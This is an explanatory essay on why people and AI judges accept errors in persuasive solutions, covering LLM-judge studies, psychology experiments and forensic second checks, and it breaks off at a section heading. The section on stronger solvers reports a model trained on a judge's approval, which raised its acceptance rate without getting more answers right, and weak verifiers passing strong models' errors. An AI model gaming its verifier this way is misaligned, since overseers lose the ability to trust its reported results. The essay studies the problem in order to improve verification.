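# Why verifiers miss errors in persuasive solutions

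## What a verifier does and how a solution can lead it past an error

Verification means deciding whether an existing solution is correct. Teachers do it when they mark exams, referees do it when they review journal submissions, and AI models now often do it on the output of other AI models. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, while multiplying two proposed factors to check them is trivial. But a person or model checking a worked solution usually reads someone else's reasoning before reaching a verdict, and can accept a mistake that it would not have made alone.

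The solver is the person or AI model that produces a candidate solution, and the verifier is the person or model that decides whether it is correct. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines these roles formally. The solver takes a problem x and returns a candidate solution, called the response r, which contains a chain of reasoning and a final answer. The verifier takes the pair (x, r) and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The response counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, which is already known to be right and is not shown to the verifier.

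That definition makes measurement easy, but it does not fit every task. A mathematical proof, for example, has no final answer to match, because the problem already states the theorem. A proof is correct if its reasoning holds up, so a proof of a true theorem can still be incorrect.

### Two rates

A verifier can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, and the correct acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions it accepts. The false acceptance rate is not enough on its own, even though accepted errors are what people worry about, because a verifier that rejects every solution has a rate of zero and is useless.

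A real verifier can also accept few wrong answers because it rejects most answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. When the answers came without explanations, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B accepted 33.3% of the wrong ones and 39.3% of the correct ones, so its verdict barely depended on whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted more of the wrong answers, 38.5%, but it also accepted 90.5% of the correct ones.

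The two rates also determine how good a solver looks to somebody who sees only the verdicts. If the solver is right a fraction p of the time, then the share of its work that passes is, as Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes it in slightly different notation:

pass rate = p × (correct acceptance rate) + (1 − p) × (false acceptance rate)

If a solver is right one time in five, and a verifier accepts every correct solution and 90% of the wrong ones, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92%. The pass rate can overstate a solver's accuracy by more when the solver is worse.

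### An error that no single line contains

Suppose the problem is to solve √(x + 3) = x + 1, and the candidate solution runs as follows.

1. √(x + 3) = x + 1
2. x + 3 = x² + 2x + 1 (squaring both sides)
3. x² + x − 2 = 0
4. (x − 1)(x + 2) = 0
5. So the solutions are x = 1 and x = −2.

Substituting 1 into the original equation makes both sides equal 2. Substituting −2 makes the left side √1 = 1 and the right side −1, so −2 is not a solution.

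Yet the algebra contains no slip. If two quantities are equal then so are their squares, so line 2 does follow from line 1, and the rest is routine. What the lines establish, read downwards, is that *if* x solves the equation, *then* x is 1 or −2. The final report needs the reverse, that 1 and −2 each solve the equation, and squaring does not run backwards, because two numbers with equal squares may have opposite signs. (The number −2 solves −√(x + 3) = x + 1, which turns into the same equation on squaring.)

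A reader who checks line by line whether each equation follows from the one above will approve every step and accept the solution. The same reader could instead substitute the two answers back into the original equation, and would reject the solution after a few seconds of arithmetic. Substituting takes no more skill than following the algebra, and probably less, but it tests the answers rather than the steps.

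A solution's framing is what it presents as the question, the cases to consider and the steps that need justifying. In the squaring example, the steps shown are all correct algebraic manipulations, and nothing prompts the reader to go back to the original equation. A verifier that adopts this framing will check the algebra carefully but still miss the error.

Checking an answer by substitution can also miss errors. Suppose a solution divides both sides of x² = 2x by x and reports x = 2. That value satisfies the equation, but the solution has lost the other root, x = 0, because dividing by x is valid only when x is not zero. A reader who questions each step is more likely to notice this than one who only tests the answer.

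An error similar to the squaring error appears in a study of how people read proofs. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short arguments. One argument was supposed to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. It begins by taking n² to be a multiple of 3, and its next line is "Then n = 3m", which assumes the conclusion it should prove. It then squares 3m, rearranges, and finishes with a garbled sentence about m. Eleven of the 18 undergraduates and none of the mathematicians accepted it.

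The mathematicians, like the students, worked through the proofs line by line. On average, half their reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line of a proof. But their eyes moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students' did, and they spent less of their time on formulae (45%, against 55% for the students). Inglis and Alcock interpret this as a search for the unstated reason that links one line to the next. This kind of reading catches the circular proof, where the bad step lies between two lines. It would catch the squaring error only if the reader also asked whether each step can be reversed.

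The circular proof comes from an earlier study, Selden and Selden's *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, in which eight undergraduates read four student-written arguments for this theorem. The undergraduates too tended to focus on surface features and were poor at telling which arguments were proofs.

### Four reasons for missing an error

An accepted error does not reveal why the verifier accepted it. There are four explanations worth keeping apart, since they call for different remedies.

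Some errors are hard for anyone to see, no matter how the solution is written. Zhou and colleagues used 15 language models as both solvers and verifiers. They scored each verifier by averaging the share of correct solutions it accepted and the share of wrong solutions it rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. On hard mathematics problems, the score levelled off at around 0.65, with little further gain for verifiers that were better at solving problems.

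A verifier may also miss an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. The model produced a fluent string of supposed recollections and answered Amanda Kessel. The right answer is Lisa Stelly, and a verifier that does not know this has little reason to doubt the recollections. More generally, Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, verification accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own ability to solve them.

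Even a knowledgeable verifier may check an argument less carefully when its author is reputable. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos showed the same arguments to 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates, with or without the author's name, and asked how persuaded they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers rated a visual argument by J. E. Littlewood 17 points higher when they knew it was his. Naming W. T. Gowers as the author of a heuristic argument raised its rating by about 8 points across both groups. Naming the source made no detectable difference to ratings of a formal proof by induction or, in a follow-up, a harder formal proof by George Pólya. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's name can only reduce doubt that remains after reading the argument. The experiment measured how persuaded people felt,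 not how many errors they missed, so it is only indirect evidence that they read reputable authors less carefully. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* reports similar evidence from interviews with nine mathematicians, whose evaluations of identical arguments shifted depending on whether the supposed author was a colleague or an undergraduate.

The remaining cause is framing, where the verifier accepts a solution because it checks only what the solution presents for checking. The error is findable, the verifier knows enough to find it, and the author's reputation plays no part. For example, framing is the cause when someone who always substitutes answers back when solving an equation alone skips that step when marking the squaring example and misses the error.

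The explanations overlap in practice, and the number of people who accept a proof isn't enough to tell them apart. The 11 undergraduates who accepted the circular proof may have been following the algebra and missed the bad line. Some may also not have known that assuming the conclusion is a fault, or may have had trouble spotting it in any proof.

### The comparison that isolates framing

To show that framing caused a verifier to accept a wrong solution, a test must keep the verifier, problem and solution the same and change only the order or visibility of the reasoning. The difficulty of the error, the verifier's knowledge and the author's identity are then the same in both conditions, so any change in the false acceptance rate must come from what the verifier had seen by the time it decided.

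Two procedures aim to weaken anchoring, the pull that something already seen, such as a number, an answer or an argument, exerts on a later judgement. Psychologists have studied this effect in people for decades. In a blind check, the verifier works without seeing the earlier conclusion or solution. In an answer-first check, the verifier records its own answer before using the candidate solution.

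Cai and colleagues showed judges the same image, question and answer, with or without a plausible explanation. Averaged over the 14 models, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers without an explanation and 70.3% with a plain one. They also accepted more of the correct answers, 87.4% compared with 76.7%. The explanation made the judges more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, but left them about as good as before at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so the change would have been easy to miss from accuracy alone.

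Ignorance does not explain all of the effect. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, persuasive explanations still raised the false acceptance rate from about 16% to 23%. But this shows only that the judges became more lenient in general, whereas the solution in the squaring example steers the reader away from one particular test. Explanations also contain some useful information, so hiding them removes evidence along with any framing.

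Changing the order avoids that difficulty because the verifier has the same material either way. Chenyu Zhou tried this on 128 grade-school mathematics questions with a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the judge. When told to recompute the answer independently and reject when uncertain, the model accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the candidate's answer still visible, it accepted 1.2%. The answers it wrote down were correct 97% of the time, so it had already been able to solve these problems.

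The drop is very large, and two features of the set-up probably contributed to it. The wrong answers came from a solver that had trained on this judge's approval, so they were errors the judge tended to accept. Zhou also defines the judge as receiving a question and an answer, and does not mention the reasoning. The result therefore isolates anchoring on an answer, which is narrower than being led by a whole argument.

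### When the solver is the more capable party

Zhou's judge is an LLM judge, a large language model used as a verifier, usually without a reference answer. Developers use LLM judges to score other models, choose among candidate solutions to the same problem, and supply the reward signal in training.

A verifier's errors matter more when its verdicts are used to train the solver. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. Here the raters are the verifiers and the first model is the solver. If the raters reliably accept some kind of wrong answer, training rewards that answer just as it rewards a right one.

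The same is true when an LLM judge replaces the human. Chenyu Zhou trained a Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its own answers. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's usual reasoning when it answered. With reasoning on, the model was right far more often, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to about ten percentage points. The inflated acceptance did not appear in a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval.

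Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker person or model judge the work of a more capable one. An examiner ordinarily knows more than the candidate, but these methods cannot rely on that advantage. Results from Zhou and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. They had one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, check the work of different solvers, using only mathematics problems that every solver had got wrong at least once. The verifier accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

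Their case studies suggest why. Weak solvers contradict themselves and make visible slips, whereas strong solvers make an early mistake, such as leaving out a case, and then reason from it consistently, as in the squaring example. When the solver was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier added little more than using the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

A capable verifier can sometimes use a solver's reasoning to catch its errors. Tu and colleagues had several models judge the small model Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions, with and without seeing its reasoning. Their figures imply that a Qwen3-8B judge accepted 50% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw the reasoning (8%, down from 29%), but also fewer correct ones (56%, down from 91%). But when the reasoning came from a stronger solver, DeepSeek-V3.1,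 every judge, including Claude, accepted more answers after reading it. Tu and colleagues suspect that this solver's reasoning looks sound even when its answer is wrong.

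## Laboratory experiments on people looking for errors

Much of the evidence so far comes from AI models, but psychologists have studied the same kind of failure in people for more than sixty years. Their tasks are usually small, such as finding a misspelled word, answering a trivia question or judging a three-line argument. This lets an experimenter plant an error, check that the reader knows enough to catch it, and change one feature at a time. But none of these tasks closely resembles checking a two-page derivation.

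### Proofreading

People read partly by prediction, and eye-tracking studies find that they look more briefly at words that are easy to guess from context. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, tested whether errors in such words are harder to see. They analysed the work of 71 students who proofread a 14-page biography of Al Gore in which 40 words had one wrong vowel. Each misspelled word was easy to guess from context for some students and hard to guess for others. For example, "systim" came after "solar" in one version and after "cosmos" in another. The students caught about 86% of the misspellings in hard-to-guess words and about 80% in easy-to-guess words. A second group, told to look for errors and not worry about understanding the text, showed a similar difference.

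That effect is small, and the kind of error matters much more. The students in the first group found 83% of the misspellings but only 52% of the missing words and 48% of the repeated words.

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, compared how well readers catch errors of spelling, grammar and meaning. The 48 readers, half aged about 20 and half about 70, had seven minutes for each passage of about 350 words, which contained eight errors of each type. One error of meaning, in a passage about the mountain Kanchenjunga, was "never" in place of "always" in a sentence about snow building up. Readers found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. They could spot a misspelling by looking at a single word, but to notice that "never" was wrong they had to relate it to the rest of the sentence, which takes more attention.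 The older readers did as well as the younger ones on spelling and worse on grammar and meaning.

In half of the passages, Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, so readers only had to correct them. Their overall success rate was 83% in these passages and 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. So people can correct many errors they fail to notice. Errors in worked solutions probably resemble errors of meaning more than misspellings. In the squaring example, every line is well formed, and the reader can find the error only by comparing the last line with the first.

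An early experiment tested writers' common complaint that they cannot proofread their own work. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life, then proofread 20 minutes later. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other students, but they found more errors in another student's essay if they had first read a clean copy of it. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, the researchers concluded that the problem with one's own writing was probably extreme familiarity rather than authorship.

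Later results are mixed. *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading* reports two eye-tracking experiments. The first found no disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing. In the second, people studied their own text until they were overfamiliar with it, and the disadvantage was not statistically significant. Harris and Perfetti describe similarly mixed results for texts written by other people. Reading a passage beforehand improved error detection in some studies and harmed it in others. One suggested reason is that the studies that found an improvement showed readers the whole essay both times, while the others showed only selected sentences at the test. These results make it hard to predict whether a verifier will find more errors on a second reading of a solution.

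Readers may miss more errors when they share the writer's habits. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, had 211 Danish high school students underline the errors in texts. In most conditions, the students were less likely to notice a type of grammar error if Danish students often make it in their own essays. But the common errors also tend to sound like the correct form, so the study cannot separate the effect of shared habits from the effect of similar sound.

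### The Moses illusion

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even if they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments, which Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. Participants had the relevant knowledge and knew that some questions might be unanswerable, but they still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions. When the question was rephrased as a true-or-false statement beginning with "Moses", the acceptance rate was 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

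Many people miss the error in the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" A common explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare a question with what they remember and answer once enough of it fits. Moses is a biblical patriarch, like Noah, and the animals and the ark match the story exactly. The answer is also a number, which draws attention away from the name. The framing of a worked solution can similarly draw attention to the algebra and away from an error elsewhere.

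A related trick question provides some of the clearest evidence that context affects what people check. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates experiments on such illusions from 1981 to 2001, including one by Barton and Sanford that asked where to bury the survivors of a crash. Depending on the wording, between 26% and 46% of people noticed that survivors shouldn't be buried when the story was about a plane crash, compared with between 73% and 93% when it was about a bicycle crash. The question is equally absurd in both cases, but burials fit a plane crash better.

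Not knowing the facts explains very little of the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 online participants 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Afterwards, they tested whether participants knew the relevant facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Participants gave the expected wrong answer to 54% of the distorted questions. Excluding questions where the participant didn't know the fact reduced this only to 52%.

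Carelessness does not explain much either. In another of their experiments, some of the 315 students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. These students fell for 40% of the distorted questions, compared with 48% for students paid only a flat fee. Büttner's table includes a Dutch study in which stressing accuracy had a larger effect. People told to put accuracy first missed 18% of the distortions, and people told to balance speed and accuracy missed 33%.

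But people who catch more distortions have not necessarily become better at telling distorted questions from sound ones. They may just be more suspicious, and so reject more of the sound questions too. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* argues that drawing attention to the critical word in earlier studies made people readier to call a question distorted, but no better at telling which questions were. Something more specific did help in one experiment in Büttner's table. People missed 30% of the distortions when an earlier question had stressed how the two names differ, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question.

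### Testing only the cases that a claim suggests

The readers in these experiments only had to notice that something was wrong. A verifier can also run tests, and whether those find an error depends on which ones the verifier thinks of.

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers, learn whether each one fitted, and announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was "increasing numbers". Only six students got it right without first announcing a wrong rule. Most of the others settled on a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two", after trying a few sets that followed it. They had tried fewer than four sets on average, while the six successful students had tried eight. After hearing that a rule was wrong, three students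 announced the same rule again in different words.

Many people took this as proof of a "confirmation bias", a wish to be proved right. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) interprets it less harshly, as a *positive test strategy* in which people examine cases where they expect to find the property in question. Whether this strategy works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

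The two algebra mistakes from the previous section illustrate the point.

- For √(x + 3) = x + 1, the faulty solution claims the set {1, −2}, and the true set is {1}. The claim is too broad. Trying each claimed value is a positive test, and it exposes −2.
- For x² = 2x, the faulty solution claims {2}, and the true set is {0, 2}. The claim is too narrow. The only positive test is to try 2, which works. To find the error, the verifier must try a number that the solution did *not* list.

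Wason's students guessed that the numbers had to increase by two, but the rule was only that they had to increase. Every set that fit their guess also fit the rule, so positive tests, which try sets that fit the guess, could never show that it was wrong. Klayman and Ha point out that Wason designed the task this way. If the students' guess had been too broad, only positive tests could have exposed the error.

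A verifier who tries only the cases that a solution discusses is using positive tests, and will not discover a case the solution left out. One possible remedy is to tell people to try to refute a claim, but Klayman and Ha describe a different one that worked well. Tweney and colleagues kept Wason's rule but told people that every set of numbers was either "DAX" or "MED", instead of saying whether it fit. People now had two rules to discover. They still used positive tests almost exclusively, but on both rules, and far more of them succeeded. The equivalent for the second equation would be to ask the verifier to describe the numbers that do *not* solve it. Anyone who tried to show that every number except 2 fails would have a reasonable chance of trying 0.

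### Believable conclusions

Experiments on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, show how much a believable conclusion can hide.

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) used an argument that can be simplified as follows: "No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow, because the premises could be true even if cigarettes were the only addictive things. The premises instead imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people do not believe.

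Evans and colleagues ran three experiments, with 24, 64 and 32 students. They told the students to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. The table gives the percentage of arguments the students accepted.

| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46 | 62 | 53 |
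| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8 | 13 | 6 |

The two bottom rows show false acceptance rates, which range from 66% to 92% for believable conclusions and from 6% to 13% for unbelievable ones. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid. The instructions in the third experiment stressed twice that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage, but the false acceptance rate for believable conclusions was still 67%.

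Belief bias has two main explanations, which Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Under selective scrutiny, people look at the conclusion and examine the logic only if they don't believe it. Under misinterpreted necessity, they do examine the logic but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they accept a conclusion that is compatible with the premises even if the premises don't force it.

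What the students said about their decisions gives some support to both. In the second experiment, 29 of the 48 students who explained themselves accepted the valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, and 24 of those 29 mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it did so. That looks like selective scrutiny, or at least like a difference between people who consulted the premises and people who did not. But consulting the premises did not protect students from the invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Of the 17 who mentioned both premises, 13 accepted it anyway. (Evans and colleagues warn that some of these explanations may be rationalisations that the students made up after deciding.)

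The second explanation matters for longer solutions too. A line in a derivation can be consistent with everything above it without following from it. A verifier who checks only whether the line fits will approve it, and reading more carefully with the same question in mind will not help much. The verifier may notice the gap by asking whether the line could be false even if everything above it is true.

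The order in which people consider the premises and conclusion may also matter. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* notes that, in the 1983 experiments, belief bias was mainly associated with referring to the conclusion first, and better reasoning with referring to the premises first. This is a correlation, and better reasoners may choose to start with the premises.

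### Anchoring and considering the opposite

A candidate solution usually tells the verifier what the answer is supposed to be. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, showed that even a meaningless number can pull a judgement towards it. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 45% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among people who had seen it stop at 10. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from the number they were given, the anchor, and adjusting too little.

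Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism in 1997, which they called selective accessibility. To compare the true value with the anchor, people consider whether the two might be equal and search their memory for facts that would fit. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when people make their own estimate. This is the positive test strategy applied to memory. If Strack and Mussweiler are right, a verifier who reads a wrong answer first will tend to think of reasons why it could be correct, and those reasons will still come to mind easily when the verifier tries to work out the answer independently.

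Anchoring is among the most reliable effects in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated 13 published findings with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples, and its four anchoring questions produced larger effects than the original study had. The evidence for selective accessibility as the explanation is weaker. Adam Harris and colleagues (2019) tried several times to reproduce a key result supporting it and could not. Anchoring is also much less reliable when a number merely appears in the background and people are not asked to compare it with anything.

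A well-known remedy comes from research on a related problem: people tend to accept studies that agree with their opinions and find fault with the methods of studies that do not. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had supporters and opponents of the death penalty evaluate research on whether it deters murder. Telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not help. Telling others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later adapted the idea to anchoring. They gave car experts a price for a used car and asked why that price might be wrong, which reduced the price's influence on the experts' own valuations.

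Asking people to be unbiased assumes that they can tell when they are being biased, whereas asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific thing to do. But considering the opposite can only bring to mind objections that the reader already has the knowledge to raise. If a solution leaves out a case that the reader has never thought of, imagining that the answer is wrong does not supply the case.

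These experiments also differ from checking a calculation. Hardly anyone knows what percentage of United Nations members are African, so participants had to guess, whereas a verifier checking an equation can often work out the right answer. A candidate answer is also usually evidence, unlike the number on a wheel. If the solver is right nine times out of ten, a verifier should give its answer some weight. Anchoring experiments therefore show that an irrelevant number can influence people, but they don't measure how strongly a proposed answer influences people who could have worked out the correct one.

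### Whether the argument is one's own

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, 2016) reports experimental evidence that people are not easily taken in by arguments, although the research above might suggest that they are.

Participants solved short reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that they were told other people had given for different answers to the same problems. For one problem, the experimenters secretly presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's. Many people noticed the swap. Of those who did not, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if it was invalid, so they were not simply rejecting every argument.

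This is good evidence that people can find faults in someone else's reasoning that they overlooked in their own, which is a reason to have a second person check a solution. But each participant had already worked on the problem and believed they had reached a different answer, so they had a reason to resist the argument they were shown. Verifiers who read a solution before attempting the problem, as is usual, have no such reason, and the experiment did not include anyone in that position. Participants may have found the faults as much because they had a rival answer in mind as because the argument appeared to be someone else's. Having verifiers solve the problem before reading the solution would give them a rival answer whenever the two disagreed.

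This also helps explain the effect of a famous name on mathematicians, described in the previous section, because Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's readers had not already committed to a competing view. So people are not equally critical of all arguments made by others, and their attitude probably depends on both who made the argument and whether they already disagree with it.

### Reading proofs

Experiments on proofs come closest to checking a solution, because the text is an argument and the reader has time to reread it. In Selden and Selden's study, eight undergraduates judged each of four student-written arguments more than once during an interview. At first, 46% of their judgements were correct, about the rate expected by chance, but by the end 81% were. The interviewer kept asking them to look again and explain their thinking, but taught them nothing about the proofs.

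Part of the explanation is probably that the students' first readings were shallow and that they already had most of the necessary knowledge. But the study had only eight students and no comparison group that simply reread the arguments without an interviewer. Students may also take repeated questions as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A fairer test would be to ask the same questions about a larger number of sound and unsound proofs and see whether students accepted more of the sound ones and fewer of the unsound ones.

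The eye movements that Inglis and Alcock recorded suggest that better reading involves comparing neighbouring lines. The mathematicians looked back and forth between such lines, doing the same kind of work that Shafto's readers had to do to notice an error of meaning. Such an error lies in how two pieces of text relate, so readers cannot see it by looking at either one alone. The eye movements may not have caused the mathematicians' better judgements, since the mathematicians also knew far more mathematics. Teaching students to move their eyes in the same way would not necessarily teach them what to look for.

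### From short tasks to long solutions

The point about positive tests is logical, so it applies to solutions of any length. It is less certain how often verifiers use only such tests, because Wason's students invented their own hypotheses and were not given a rule with a long argument for it. An argument might make people rely even more on positive tests, or it might give them more points to question.

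The proofreading results suggest that errors will be harder to notice when they depend on lines that are far apart. In a long solution, an assumption made on the first page may fail in a step on the third. Shafto's passages fitted on a single page, and the Moses questions were one sentence long, so neither line of research shows how quickly detection falls with distance. An omitted case may be even harder to notice. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is a missing word, which Harris and Perfetti's students noticed about half the time. But a missing word usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, while a solution can read smoothly without one of its cases.

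Another difference is that participants in most of these experiments knew they were looking for errors, and errors were frequent. The life of Al Gore had one roughly every five or six lines, and half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were distorted. Someone checking a capable solver's work may see a long run of correct solutions before a wrong one, which might make the error easier to miss. Harris and Perfetti's third experiment gives a hint of this effect. They told students that it was a study of reading comprehension and added a note asking them to circle any errors they noticed. Detection of misspellings fell to 71%, and detection of missing words fell from 52% to 34%.

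The largest gap is that none of these experiments isolated the effect of framing. That would require giving similar groups of people the same long problem, having one group solve it alone and the other check a flawed solution, and counting how many in each group made the error. The Moses experiments come closest because they confirm that people knew the fact they failed to use, but they tested trivia questions rather than arguments written to solve a problem. Apart from the famous names in Inglis and Mejia-Ramos's study, the experiments also did not examine what happens when the author is more capable than the reader. A weak verifier might trust such an author too much or might be unable to follow the reasoning. To tell which, an experiment would have to measure the verifier's own ability on the same problems.

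## Studies of second checks in working professions

Many workplaces have a second professional check the first one's conclusion. In a crime laboratory, for example, one examiner (the solver) may conclude that a bullet came from a suspect's gun, and a colleague (the verifier) then repeats the comparison before the laboratory reports the result. The two usually have similar training, so lack of knowledge is less likely to explain a missed error than it was for the undergraduates reading proofs. But the verifier often knows the first examiner's conclusion before starting, which may make errors harder to catch.

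### Firearms examiners

When a gun fires, its parts scratch and dent the bullet and the cartridge case. Firearms examiners compare these marks under a microscope to judge whether two items came from the same gun. They have no fixed rule for how similar the marks must be, so a colleague's opinion can influence their answer.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes ordinary and blind verification at the Houston Forensic Science Center. The second examiner can read the first examiner's notes and conclusions in an ordinary verification but not in a blind one. After a blind verification, a manager records both conclusions, and the two examiners then discuss them. The laboratory uses blind verification only for cases that managers select.

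Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, know of only one empirical study of verification in firearms work, a European field study by Erwin Mattijssen and colleagues titled *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (2020). According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence for 42.3% of proposed conclusions when the review was blind and 12.5% when it was not. The odds of disagreement were about five times as high in blind reviews.

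Professional status also mattered, but accounts differ on how. Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Interpol review of forensic firearm examination 2019–2022*, write that higher-status examiners had more influence on the discussion after the review. The odds that their proposed conclusion became the final one were about 2.5 times higher. Scurich and Albright instead report that blinding made a bigger difference when the first examiner had the higher status. Mattijssen worked on the study, so his account is probably more reliable. It implies that status affects who wins a disagreement, but doesn't show whether status also affects what the verifier sees in the evidence.

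A verifier can also learn a colleague's opinion informally. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, give the example of an examiner who hands over a case and remarks that it is an easy identification. They present this as a risk to manage and did not measure how often it happens or what effect it has.

### Why more disagreement is not always more accuracy

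The field study is good evidence that knowing the first conclusion changes what a second examiner concludes. But it used real cases, in which nobody knew for certain which gun had fired the bullet, so it cannot show whether the blind reviewers were right more often.

Suppose two examiners each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases, they will on average both be right in 81, both be wrong in one, and disagree in 18. Each will be right in nine of those 18. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, the final answer will still be right 90% of the time. The same is true if they always defer to the more senior examiner, who in this example is no more accurate. The blind check identifies 18 cases to review, but accuracy improves only if the reviewers choose the right answer in more than half of them.

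Some of the disagreements may also have been minor, because the examiners were judging the strength of the evidence. Mattijssen and colleagues describe another study in which examiners compared identical casts of cartridge cases. On one set, 23.5% of the conclusions differed from the consensus, but across the study almost all the variation was between three grades of "inconclusive". Few examiners declared a match where others ruled one out.

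Laboratories can learn more about accuracy by creating cases with known answers. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 mock cases that the Houston laboratory slipped into its examiners' normal work. The laboratory found no unsatisfactory results in 570 determinations. However, of the comparisons where the true answer was a match or non-match, the examiners called 40.3% inconclusive.

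In a 2023 commercial test, examiners received bullets from a known gun and four other bullets, none of which came from that gun. One of the four was easy to rule out because it came from a different type of gun. For the other three, 19.2% of responses were false matches, about a third correctly ruled out a match, and the rest were inconclusive. One examiner who reported a false match said that a qualified colleague had verified it. The colleague already knew the examiner's conclusion and agreed without further discussion. This single case doesn't show how often non-blind verifiers accept errors.

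A blind check might not have caught this error. The examiners' professional association investigated the test and found that some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match. A second examiner who made the same assumption could have reached the same wrong answer without seeing the first one, because hiding a conclusion does not remove misleading expectations that come from the question itself.

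Several examiners can also agree on a wrong answer. Scurich and Albright mention a 2024 incident at a Rhode Island crime laboratory in which three examiners declared a match between items that must have come from different types of gun.

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes an Oregon ruling from April 2024 on a second examiner's check of firearms evidence. The court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that the second examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the verifier had known those conclusions before starting. Dror's broader concern is double counting. If the second opinion depends partly on the first, a jury that treats them as independent will give the evidence too much weight.

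### How many fingerprint errors a blind check could catch

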